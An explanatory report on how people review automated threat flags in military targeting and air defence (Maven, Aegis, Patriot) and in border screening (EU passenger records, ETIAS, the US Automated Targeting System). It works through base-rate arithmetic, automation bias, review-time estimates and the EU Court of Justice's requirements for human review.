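# Human review of AI threat flags in military and border surveillance: procedures, evidence on automation bias, and accountability

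## What a threat flag is and how its review can fail

Military forces and border agencies collect more images, radar tracks and passenger records than their staff can examine, so they use software to pick out the few that may matter. A threat flag is an automated output that marks a person, object or place as a possible threat needing attention or action. It may mark a vehicle in drone video, an aircraft approaching a ship or a name on a flight booking. In most of these systems, a human reviewer must confirm the flag, reject it or pass it on before anyone fires a weapon, detains a traveller or refuses entry. Researchers and officials disagree about how often reviewers catch the software's mistakes.

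Agencies let machines do the first sorting because of the volume of data. In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS.

### From data to flag

Most flagging software calculates a score before it flags anything. *Receiver operating characteristic and confidence error metrics* (2005), a paper on assessing target-recognition systems, describes a system that gives each object a score between zero and one, the predicted probability that it is a target. The designer or operator chooses a threshold, and the software flags whatever scores above it. GlobalSpec's *Detection and False-Alarm Probabilities*, an engineering reference text, lists the four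 possible results. A real target is a correct detection if it scores above the threshold and a miss if it scores below. A harmless object is a false alarm if it scores above the threshold and leads to no action if it scores below. Reviewers normally see only what scored above the threshold, so they don't see the misses.

Maven Smart System, the US military's main software platform for intelligence and targeting, is a working example. Its computer-vision models, programs trained to recognise objects in images, search live satellite and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target. Human analysts review and validate the labels. According to CSIS's account of public demonstrations, a user can then select a boxed target, compare available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen.

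A flag can be correct but too general for the next decision. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) draws on her time as head of analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite imagery for the US government. She notes that an intelligence analyst may need to know only that an object is a tank, while a decision to strike it may depend on whether it is a T-72 or a T-90, two types of Russian tank. AI models trained on a fixed set of images also go out of date as an adversary modifies its equipment and camouflage.

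Border surveillance software often uses personal data. Airlines pass booking details, known as passenger name records, to governments, and software can compare them with a watch list or score them against a pattern drawn from earlier cases. Suppose the pattern gives points for a ticket bought in cash on the day of travel, for a particular route, and for a phone number that also appears in an investigation file. The software flags any traveller whose score passes a threshold, and an officer reads the booking and decides whether to question that person. Many harmless people buy late tickets in cash. As the National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) points out, data of this kind mostly concern ordinary, law-abiding people, so they are the ones wrong flags intrude on.

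Setting the threshold means choosing between two kinds of error, false alarms and missed threats. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with a hypothetical screening of 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies, using a test more accurate than the council believed polygraphs to be. With a sensitive threshold, the test catches 8 of the spies but also fails 1,598 loyal employees. With a stricter threshold for failing someone, only 39 loyal employees fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. At any fixed level of accuracy, the council explains, moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other, though a more accurate test can reduce both.

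Some systems show the reviewer a confidence score with the flag, which helps only if the reviewer can interpret it. Suppose half of a model's training images contained targets, and 90% of the training images that scored 0.9 did. If the model is then used in a region where one object in 10,000 is a target, and targets and harmless objects look much as they did in training, an object scoring 0.9 has about a 0.09% chance of being a target, because harmless objects vastly outnumber targets. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), recommends that systems provide confidence scores to help operators judge an output's reliability. Pierson reports that US intelligence and defence organisations have little doctrine on how to handle these scores.

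### What the reviewer is there to do

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends a course of action that a human may accept or reject. Maven is one when it ranks weapons for a strike, and so is a passenger-scoring tool that advises an officer to question someone. The EDPS classes such systems as partially automated. Before it makes a recommendation, the software has already selected which data count and which options to display. The paper argues that where staff rely heavily on the recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were fully automated and build in safeguards to match.

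Reviewers either must approve each action, often called having a human "in the loop", or supervise a system that acts by itself unless they stop it, often called "on the loop". Some weapons offer both arrangements. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Aegis, the US Navy's ship-based air-defence system, with Patriot, the Army's ground-based one. Both have a mode in which the system identifies and prioritises threats but a user must launch every engagement, and another in which the system fires at anything meeting set criteria and a human can halt it.

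The difference matters most when a distracted or overloaded reviewer does nothing. If each shot needs approval, the launcher does not fire, which is dangerous when the threat is real. If the reviewer only supervises, the missile launches even when the flag is wrong.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error that it causes. A commission error is acting on a wrong flag or recommendation, as when an operator fires on a friendly aircraft that the software marked as hostile. An omission error is failing to notice or act on something because the system did not flag it, as when an officer waves through a nervous traveller with inconsistent papers because the screen shows nothing. Stein (2026), writing about safety regulation in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, attributes omission errors to reviewers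 treating the absence of a flag as evidence that nothing is wrong. The flag may be absent only because the threat lay outside what the system could detect, or because its training data were incomplete.

The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting machine advice that is correct or more reliable than the alternative. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) point out in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that the two lines of research lead to different expectations about national security. Research on automation bias suggests that people are often overconfident in AI, while research on algorithm aversion finds that they are warier of algorithms as the stakes of a decision rise. A reviewer who dismisses a correct flag lets a threat through, but this is not an omission error, because the system did raise the alarm.

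### A worked example

Suppose 1,000,000 travellers pass through a screening system and 100 of them are real threats, so the base rate of threats is 0.01%. The system catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (its false-positive rate). It therefore produces 90 correct flags and 9,999 wrong ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%.

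Written out, with b for the base rate, d for the share of threats detected and f for the false-positive rate:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

A reviewer now examines all 10,089 flags, confirming 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones.

| Stage | Real threats | Harmless travellers | Share who are real threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| All travellers | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the system | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
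| Confirmed by the reviewer | 81 | about 500 | about 14% |

*An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, by the digital-rights group epicenter.works, uses almost the same figures to argue against the mass screening of passenger records. In its example, the system flags 99 of 100 terrorists in a population of a million, along with 9,999 innocent people. Someone who hears that the system fails 1% of the time may conclude that a flagged person is 99% likely to be a terrorist, when the true figure is about 1%. All these numbers are illustrative, but the pattern holds for any screening tool that looks for something very rare.

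Precision is low mainly because threats are rare. If one person in ten were a threat, the same system's precision would rise to about 91%. The National Research Council calculated how many false alarms accompany each correct detection across a range of accuracies, thresholds and base rates, and found that the base rate mattered far more than accuracy or threshold. A flagging tool that performed well on a battlefield full of enemy vehicles could therefore produce mostly false alarms over a quiet border, even if it recognised vehicles equally well in both places.

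In the example, review spares roughly 9,500 harmless travellers and raises precision about fifteenfold. But of every seven flags the reviewer confirms, six are for harmless people, so a confirmed flag may justify a few questions but is a poor basis for detention. The National Research Council took a similar view of polygraph screening. It advised agencies to use a positive result only to trigger a detailed investigation, never as grounds for action against an employee. It also observed that doctors can follow an imperfect screening test with a more accurate one. A human reviewer can serve as that more accurate test only with something the machine lacked, such as another sensor, a document, a conversation with the traveller or more time.

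The reviewer also dismissed 9 of the 90 correct flags, and the system never flagged 10 other threats, so 19 of the 100 threats got through. Even a flawless reviewer would have missed those 10. Catching them requires either a lower threshold, which would produce more false alarms, or a check that does not depend on flags, such as stopping a few travellers at random.

The 5% figure assumes that the reviewer can recognise the software's mistakes. But the software flagged the 9,999 harmless people because their data resemble those of a threat, and a reviewer reading the same booking record may well find them suspicious for the same reasons. If the reviewer confirms half of the wrong flags, the 81 correct confirmations come with about 5,000 wrong ones, and precision falls to 1.6%. If the reviewer confirms wrong flags as readily as correct ones, at 90% each, precision is back at 0.9%, and the review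 has only discarded a tenth of the flags of both kinds. An agency could badly overestimate the value of its review if it tested its officers on ordinary travellers, found a 5% error rate and applied that rate to flagged ones.

The work can also change how a reviewer treats flags over time. In the example, one flag in 112 is correct, so an officer who rejected every flag unread would be right 99.1% of the time, compared with 95% for the careful reviewer in the table. Such low precision can train a reviewer to dismiss flags, since nearly every rejection is correct and a traveller wrongly let through may never come to the officer's attention again. A system with very few errors can instead train the reviewer to accept flags. The EDPS warns that people monitoring a system gradually become less vigilant when obvious failures are rare.

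### Over-trust and under-trust

Two rates describe how a reviewer handles flags: the share of wrong flags confirmed and the share of correct flags rejected. Over-trust tends to raise the first, and under-trust tends to raise the second. The next table shows how five hypothetical reviewers would handle the same 90 correct and 9,999 wrong flags.

| Reviewer | Correct flags confirmed | Wrong flags confirmed | Threats confirmed | Harmless people confirmed | Precision |
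|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 90% | 5% | 81 | 500 | 14% |
| Accepts most flags | 98% | 60% | 88 | 6,000 | 1.4% |
| Distrusts the system | 60% | 2% | 54 | 200 | 21% |
| Errs in both directions | 60% | 30% | 54 | 3,000 | 1.8% |
| Has better information | 95% | 2% | 86 | 200 | 30% |

Suppose the agency, worried about over-trust, warns the reviewer in the first row that the software is usually wrong, and the reviewer starts to behave like the one who distrusts the system. About 300 fewer harmless people face action, but 27 more threats get through. Precision rises, so an agency that tracked only precision would record a success. The warning worked much like a stricter threshold and made the reviewer no better at telling correct flags from wrong ones. Better information does improve that ability, which is why the last reviewer makes fewer errors of both kinds than the first.

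The same reviewer can accept some flags too readily and dismiss others too readily. An officer might accept flags on travellers from an unfamiliar country but dismiss flags on people who seem respectable. That officer's confirmation rate over a year could still look reasonable, because the two kinds of error can offset each other in the average.

Error counts alone do not show how much reviewers trust the software. A reviewer may confirm a wrong flag because the image is misleading, and would have made the same mistake without the software. To find automation bias, a researcher has to know what the reviewer would have decided without the machine's output, or with different output. A high rate of agreement does not prove bias by itself. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations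 in 95% of cases. The officers may have accepted the recommendations without thinking, or they may have checked them carefully and found little to correct.

Pierson describes American imagery analysts as wary of automation, whereas concern about human review usually centres on over-trust. Analysts learn to interpret images by hand and validate conclusions personally, she writes, and they treat automation as advisory even where models outperform people working alone. She attributes this to the profession holding analysts personally responsible for judgements that may influence military action. Pierson is arguing for faster adoption of the technology, and she bases this account more on her knowledge of the profession than on counts of correct flags rejected. Whether this caution amounts to under-trust depends on how accurate the models are on the images those analysts actually handle. Checking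 everything by hand delays warnings and leaves imagery unexamined if the models are as good as she believes, but some of that checking catches errors if they perform worse in the field than in trials.

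## Who reviews flags in military targeting and air defence

In US military targeting, an intelligence analyst handles a flag first, and targeting staff, a legal adviser and a commander also take part before a strike. An air-defence crew, by contrast, may have to complete the whole review in under a minute. Published doctrine assigns these responsibilities, but the armed forces release little about how long the checks take or how often they stop a strike.

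### One flag through the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the military sequence from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides the American version into six phases, which can overlap: the commander's guidance, target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision, execution and assessment. In deliberate targeting, staff plan strikes on targets they already know about. In dynamic targeting, they deal with targets that turn up during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period, so they have less time for every check.

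Suppose that software analyzing drone video flags a well-drilling truck beside a warehouse as a rocket launcher.

Some decisions about a flagged truck are made before the flag appears. The commander's guidance covers priorities, criteria for identifying targets, and who may validate targets or approve the target list on the commander's behalf. If the commander has delegated those powers, a more junior officer may decide what happens to the truck.

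The analyst can watch the video, compare it with other images or signals, and confirm, correct or reject the label. Later reviewers may not see the same evidence. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven, reports that the system restricts data and adapts its screens to each user's role and security clearance.

Flags drawn from communications data can be harder to check. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account from a group that monitors civilian harm in war, describes software that scores residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy army and classifies anyone who scores 7 or more as a member. One man scores 7, and an analyst has three minutes to review his posts, contacts and movements. The analyst cannot read the local dialect, has no translator on duty, and confirms the score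 without opening all the evidence. A fictional case cannot show how often this happens, but it illustrates how a reviewer can have plenty of material on screen and no independent way to test it.

If the analyst confirms that the truck is a launcher, a component command of the force, such as land or air, develops it as a target and nominates it to the joint commander's staff. A separate instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff covers the electronic folder kept on each target, a sample checklist, and the vetting and validation steps. Vetting checks whether the intelligence is accurate, while validation checks whether a strike would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force. Staff can ask for more intelligence, restrict the target or drop it. They also receive the nominating command's reasoning, which in this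 case starts from the belief that the truck is a launcher.

Targeting staff then estimate the civilian harm that a particular weapon would cause at a given place and time, and civil affairs staff advise on nearby civilians and protected sites. The estimate and advice can lead planners to choose a smaller weapon, another aim point or a later hour. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical case in which software also produces this estimate. When the target is about to move, an analyst asks for new strike options using only aircraft already in the area. The available weapon has a larger blast radius, so the software revises its estimate, and the officers weigh the extra risk to civilians against the risk that the target escapes. Such an estimate measures harm around the target, so it would not reveal that the truck is a drilling rig, and it might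 leave the rig's crew out of the civilian count.

A military lawyer (the staff judge advocate) advises on the rules of engagement and on international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), which includes the duties to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid excessive civilian harm. The lawyer can question the evidence or advise against the strike, but the commander or an officer with delegated authority decides whether to approve, refuse or delay it, and can demand another look. Both the lawyer and the deciding officer rely on what the earlier stages passed to them unless they ask for the original video.

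The unit that carries out the strike may get one more look at the target. A pilot with a camera on the truck can report that the target seems wrong and hold fire, but a crew launching a missile at map coordinates from hundreds of kilometres away may not see the truck at all. When analysts assess the damage afterwards, images of a burnt truck can confirm that the weapon worked without showing what the truck was, so the force may record a success and never learn that the flag was wrong.

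The protection these reviewers provide depends on how independently they judge. If four reviewers each had an even chance of spotting the error, and each judged the truck afresh, the error would get past all of them about 6% of the time. If the last three accepted the analyst's label, the error would get past them 50% of the time, though the approval record could list the same four names.

Doctrine sets out the order of the steps and how responsibility is divided, but it is weaker evidence of what happens in a particular operation. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reviewed public reports from the United States, Ukraine and Israel and found that people without privileged access can rarely tell what part the software played in a given use of force. The 2018 publication also predates Maven's spread across the US military. Rosen and Anderson-Samways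 read Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, as not covering decision-support systems.

### The Maven Smart System in late 2026

Maven handles much of this sequence in one piece of software. It combines drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and documents on a single map, along with the positions of friendly forces and civilian populations. CSIS reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources in 2024 and the number has since grown considerably. After a user chooses a target and a weapon, the software passes the request up the chain of command for approval and later stores the damage assessment.

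Use of the Maven Smart System grew quickly during the war with Iran. A senior Pentagon official said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Marine Corps widened its access from 1 October. Many of these users may never review a threat flag. The system now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), an article named after the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

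Stanley has said that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In March he described how staff previously moved detections by hand from one system to the next. Copying by hand wastes time and introduces errors, such as mistyped coordinates. But it also gave another person a reason to look at each detection, so a unit that removes the copying loses that check unless it assigns someone to do it.

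Maven's computer-vision models draw boxes around objects in video, while its large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, let analysts ask questions in ordinary language. A former Maven technology chief told the journalist Katrina Manson that the language models can find patterns across thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. CSIS, citing unpublished documentation from Palantir, the company that builds the platform, also describes tools for analysing uploaded documents and building software assistants. An anonymous official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but neither figure comes with an error rate.

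When software draws a box around a truck, a reviewer can compare it with the video. To verify a language model's statement that three trucks follow a supply pattern, the reviewer may need to reopen dozens of detections and look for ones the model ignored. Public sources do not establish how often a model's summary reaches an officer approving a strike, or whether staff must verify it first.

The language models in Maven changed during 2026. Anthropic's Claude supplied Maven's language functions until the company and the Pentagon fell out over contract limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In September, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said Maven had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said Maven users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better"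 and found xAI's Grok faster. In October, Palantir's technology chief said the change had not disrupted operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Both men have an interest in the switch appearing smooth, and neither statement included a measure of accuracy. Analysts who had learned which mistakes Claude tended to make would have had to learn those of its replacements.

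### Twenty people in place of two thousand

In the best-known claim about Maven's efficiency, Probasco writes that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. She drew on interviews between June 2023 and February 2024, public material and a visit to one development exercise. She withheld operational details because the system was in use, and she does not define "performance" in the comparison. The Corps achieved the result in a series of exercises that ranged from simulations to live fire at practice targets. Such exercises can test speed and coordination well, but they put no real civilians at risk of being mistaken for fighters.

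Later accounts repeat Probasco's comparison and sometimes alter it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites her for a hundredfold reduction in the time needed to target accurately, but the hundredfold difference in her comparison is in the number of staff. CSIS quotes the comparison as a measure of productivity and judges that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of analytical rigour. It gives no figures on wrong targets accepted or correct ones rejected.

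A smaller cell does not necessarily do less checking. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, has said that before such technology staff spent about 3% of their time analysing data and 97% collecting it. If that held for the 2,000-person cell, its analysis equalled the full-time work of 60 people. Twenty people doing only analysis would do a third as much. Analysis would therefore fall by much less than headcount, though the loss would still be large if the cell handled as many targets. This is only a rough guide, because Cukor was describing military work in general.

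Army leaders also hoped that firing units would eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions both to choose and to dismiss targets. A cell of 20 people, all on duty at once, would have 72 seconds of staff time for each decision.

### How long a reviewer has

Review time depends on the size of the team, the hours it works and the number of flags:

minutes per reviewer per flag = (people × hours × 60 × share of time spent on review) / (flags × reviewers per flag)

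The following illustrative figures assume a team of 20 people who each work eight hours a day, or 9,600 minutes in total. The middle column assumes that one person checks each flag and that nobody has other duties. The last column assumes that two people check each flag separately and that the team spends half its time on other work, such as matching weapons to targets and assessing damage.

| Flags a day | One reviewer per flag, no other duties | Two reviewers per flag, half the time on other work |
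|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 hour 36 minutes | 24 minutes each |
| 342 | 28 minutes | 7 minutes each |
| 1,000 | 9 minutes 36 seconds | 2 minutes 24 seconds each |
| 5,000 | 1 minute 55 seconds | 29 seconds each |

The second row uses a real volume. According to Harper, Stanley said that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, an average of 342 a day. CSIS gives more than 1,000 for the first 24 hours. The times in the table are not estimates of how long anyone spent on those targets, because more than one team probably worked on them and planners may have studied many of the sites for years. But the strike count leaves out flags that reviewers rejected. If they rejected half of all flags, 342 strikes a day would mean 684 flags to check.

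Daily averages also understate the workload in the busiest hours. If seven of the 20 people are on shift when 100 flags arrive in an hour, they have just over four minutes of staff time for each flag, even if the day's total is modest. With one reviewer per flag, the full team would have three minutes for each, as in Airwars' story, if 3,200 flags arrived in a day.

A sensible team would spend more time on difficult flags. At 1,000 flags a day, it could spend two minutes on each of 900 easy ones and 78 minutes on each of the other 100. This works if the team can tell which flags are difficult. The drilling rig might look easy because the image is clear, the confidence score is high and the shape is much like a launcher's. To discover the mistake, someone would have to find an older picture of the site or ask what stood there last month, and two minutes may not be enough for that. Witnesses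 warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

### Air defence: approve or veto

Air-defence crews cannot usually send a flag to another office for study. Radar detects an object, and software tracks it, estimates its speed, height and heading, and ranks the threat it poses. The crew sees a symbol and a set of numbers, often with no picture of the object. Operators can query its transponder, compare its path with known air routes, try to contact it by radio or change its classification. Militaries have used such automated aids for decades. As Nadibaidze and colleagues explain, traditional systems follow pre-programmed rules and give the same output for the same input, so a crew can in principle know exactly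 why the system raised an alarm. Crews can rarely know this when the alarm comes from a model trained on images.

The time available to review a flag varies greatly. An airliner flying at 250 metres a second, first detected 200 kilometres away, takes more than 13 minutes to arrive. Radar detects a missile flying just above the sea much later because the curve of the Earth hides it. Suppose a ship's radar first detects such a missile 25 kilometres away, and the system takes 10 seconds to track and flag it. The ship must destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres away, and its interceptor takes 6 seconds to reach that distance. The crew then has about 50 seconds to decide if the missile flies at 300 metres a second, or about 6 seconds if it flies at 900.

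If the crew does not decide in time, Aegis and Patriot hold fire in modes where a person must approve each launch, and fire in modes where a person can only veto. For example, an operator who reacts in time to 70% of flags and misjudges 10% of those would fail to react in time to 30% of all flags and misjudge another 7%.

| Mode | Real threats the system does not fire at | Harmless objects it fires at |
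|---|---|---|
| A person must approve | 37% | 7% |
| A person can only veto | 7% | 37% |

The operator is equally skilled in both rows, and only the mode differs. A crew under missile attack far from any air route has good reason to choose veto mode. That mode would be reckless near a busy civilian corridor, where most tracks are harmless and crews usually have minutes to check them. Requiring approval does not remove the 7%, and a crew can make a mistake even when the machine is right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin say this happened when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

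An operator's veto can also be nominal. If the system fires as soon as a track meets its criteria, the operator has no time to object before launch and can at most destroy the interceptor in flight, if the weapon allows it. The most important human decisions then come earlier, when the crew sets the criteria, chooses the area where they apply and turns on the automatic mode. These modes are publicly known, but armed forces generally keep secret the criteria they load for a given operation, so outsiders usually cannot judge how much time a particular crew had to intervene.

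## Border screening: who reviews flags and what official figures show

Border reviewers often have more time than an air-defence crew because they can receive travellers' data before the journey begins, but they are looking for something much rarer. Germany's passenger-data office processed records covering about 177 million air passengers in 2025, and its software produced one case to review for about every 700 passengers, according to the Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), a government answer to questions from members of parliament. Counts like these let outsiders see how often border reviewers reject the software's flags, a rate that armed forces seldom reveal.

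### Air-passenger records in the European Union

The EU's Passenger Name Record Directive of 2016 requires airlines to send the booking records for every flight into or out of the EU to a national office called a passenger information unit. They send them a day or two before departure and again when boarding closes. A record can include the passenger's name, itinerary, contact details, means of payment and baggage, much of it as the customer or travel agent typed it.

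The unit's software compares each record with databases of people and objects police are looking for, such as wanted suspects and stolen passports. It can also test the record against preset criteria that describe behaviour investigators associate with a crime.

Suppose a woman called Maria Silva books a flight from São Paulo to Frankfurt, and the German police are looking for another Maria Silva on suspicion of fraud. The software flags the booking, and a reviewer at the Federal Criminal Police Office's passenger information unit compares the two entries. If the booking includes a date of birth, the reviewer may be able to reject the match in seconds. But bookings often lack one, and *Passenger data at German police many matches but far fewer hits* (2021) lists missing birth dates and similar spellings of names among the causes of false matches.

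If the reviewer cannot rule her out, the unit alerts the Federal Police or customs, and an officer looks for her at the airport. The officer can check her passport and ask her questions, which the software and the first reviewer could not do. The officer can still be wrong, partly because people often make mistakes when they compare a stranger's face with a photograph.

A flag from preset criteria is harder to check than a match with a wanted person, because the reviewer has no birth date on file to compare with the passenger's. Suppose the criteria describe drug couriers who buy a ticket at short notice, fly a certain route and stay two days. The reviewer has to decide whether the trip has a likely innocent explanation, perhaps using only the booking that triggered the flag.

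The response at the airport depends on the type of alert. The table shows the alerts on people that German officers acted on in 2025, after finding the passenger and confirming that they were the person named in the alert.

| Type of alert | What it asks officers to do | Cases in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted open check | Stop and check the traveller openly | 5,408 |
| Whereabouts | Establish where the person is living or staying | 2,848 |
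| Police observation or covert check | Record the journey without revealing the alert | 2,549 |
| Arrest | Detain the person | 1,556 |
| Refusal of entry | Turn the person back | 458 |

Someone who goes through a covert check may never learn of it, and so has no occasion to report a mistake.

### What the Court of Justice requires

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's passenger-data law in 2017, and the country's Constitutional Court referred ten questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). According to the CJEU's press summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the judges upheld the underlying EU directive on condition that governments interpret its powers restrictively. In the full judgment, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), they held that because the software produces so many false matches, the system's suitability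 "essentially depends" on how well people check its results.

A person must therefore review every match. Governments must give reviewers clear rules, and each unit needs objective criteria for deciding whether the passenger may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. In Maria Silva's case, one criterion might require a matching birth date or document number as well as a matching name. Reviewers must also check that the result is not discriminatory. If they find nothing to support a reasonable suspicion, the unit must not pass the match on.

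The unit has to keep records of the automated processing and the human review. Police and border officers may not make a decision that seriously affects someone based only on the software's output, and if the reviewer's conclusion differs from the software's result, they must follow the reviewer's. This protects a wrongly flagged passenger only if the reviewer catches the error.

The judgment also limits what the software may look for. Units may compare bookings only with databases of people and objects that are sought or under alert, so they may not search other government or commercial data. Preset criteria may concern how someone prepares for and makes a journey, but not race, religion, political opinion or other protected characteristics. Even neutrally worded criteria may not put people with those characteristics at a particular disadvantage. The criteria must also include evidence in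 the passenger's favour. For the courier pattern, a long record of similar family visits might weigh against the suspicion raised by a late ticket.

The judges read the word "pre-determined" as excluding self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention or review. They added that artificial intelligence can be so opaque that nobody can tell why a program produced a match. That would leave a reviewer with no reasons to test and a traveller with none to challenge in court. The wording leaves room for argument about models that engineers train on past cases and then freeze before use. Such a model doesn't change its own criteria, but a reviewer may still be unable to explain its matches, so the objection about opacity could also apply.

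The authorities must ensure that a traveller can understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to sue, but they don't necessarily have to disclose the criteria at that stage. If the case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria and how the program applied them. The traveller must have the same opportunity unless state security is at stake.

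### How far governments have complied

Nearly three years after the judgment, the European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) reported that some countries had begun to adapt but there was still "a substantial lack of implementation efforts". The board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, did not name the countries or say which of the court's requirements each had met. It urged them to change their laws and practice.

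The board wants the facts behind a search to support a reasonable suspicion before the software runs, so that human review of individual matches is an additional safeguard. It also recommends clear rules on what the authorities tell travellers, because officials' interest in secrecy conflicts with the right to an effective remedy. The board's statement is good evidence of slow legal change, but it contains no audit of reviewers' decisions, so it does not show how carefully they work.

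The court ruled out keeping every passenger's data for five years, and in 2025 the German system automatically deleted about 586 million records after six months. The court also said that, without a genuine terrorist threat, governments may cover only selected routes inside the EU. At the end of 2025, Germany was processing data from all incoming EU routes and 235 outgoing ones. The government says it chooses flights by risk assessment. The European Data Protection Board accepts that a country may cover every route if it has assessed each one properly. Germany's compliance therefore depends on the quality of its assessments, which the government's answer to parliament does not set out.

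The court also requires regular review of the preset criteria, partly to reduce false matches. Germany had 83 sets of criteria in use in October 2025, according to the Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025). The Federal Police had asked for 53 of them, customs for 27 and the Federal Criminal Police Office for three. The oldest set had been in use since December 2021. Officials may have reviewed it many times and found it still useful, but the published list gives only start dates and running times.

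### ETIAS, the EU travel authorisation

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), which has not yet started, will require visitors who do not need a visa, such as British and American tourists, to obtain a €20 authorisation before they travel. Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported an indefinite postponement in August. Corry's *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (2026) reported that there was still no launch date in mid-October and attributed the delay to the Entry/Exit System, the EU's new register of border crossings. Rowland's *ETIAS* (2026) described a launch in 2026 as unlikely. According to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*, the European Commission has said only that it will set a date "once all conditions are in place".

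Under the 2018 regulation that created ETIAS, an applicant fills in an online form, and software compares it with EU, Europol and Interpol databases and a dedicated watch list. The software also applies screening rules based on combinations of characteristics such as age range, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. If nothing matches, the system issues the authorisation without human review.

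A match goes first to a central unit run by Frontex, the EU's border agency. Its staff have up to 12 hours to check whether the data match the applicant. If the data match, or if doubts remain, the file goes to a national unit in one of the participating countries. That unit assesses the risk and makes the decision. It can ask for more documents or, in some cases, an interview.

If an applicant's age, city and occupation fit a screening rule, the central unit can confirm the match. But the match is weak evidence about him personally, because thousands of others may fit the same rule. The regulation therefore forbids the national unit from automatically refusing anyone because of such a match. Its officer must assess him individually, and the officer's main advantage over the software is that he or she can ask the applicant for more information.

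If the software clears a real threat, a border guard may still catch it later. A refused applicant can appeal in the country that made the decision. Border guards will eventually refuse entry to travellers without an authorisation. However, during a grace period after the first months of operation, travellers can enter once without one if they meet the other conditions, according to an information pack from Malta's data protection authority, IDPC (2026).

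ETIAS has no operational error figures because it has no applicants. It also uses personal characteristics, whereas the court preferred passenger-record criteria that concern a traveller's conduct. In *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022), EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, expected the judgment to have consequences well beyond airline bookings and cited ETIAS as another system that combines automated assessment with manual review.

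### Traveller risk assessment in the United States

US Customs and Border Protection uses software called the Automated Targeting System to assess people travelling to the country. The system compares airline bookings and passport data with watch lists, warrants and records of earlier inspections, and applies rules based on past investigations and intelligence. The Department of Homeland Security has said that the module for travellers checks whether a person matches a record or rule and, unlike the one for cargo, gives no numerical score, although people often call the process risk scoring.

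Officers at the agency's National Targeting Center review matches before the flight, with access to travel history and law-enforcement databases. They can clear the traveller, recommend that the airline refuse boarding, or leave an instruction for the officers at the airport of arrival. Airlines usually follow a recommendation to refuse boarding, so an officer who never meets the traveller may in effect decide whether they fly.

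At the airport, the officer at the first desk sees the traveller, the passport and any alert on the screen. The officer can admit the traveller or refer him to secondary inspection, a longer examination in a separate area. Officers there may question him, search his luggage and examine his phone. They may then admit him, refuse entry, let him withdraw his application to enter, or detain him. Once they establish that a traveller is a US citizen, they must admit him, though they can still question and search him.

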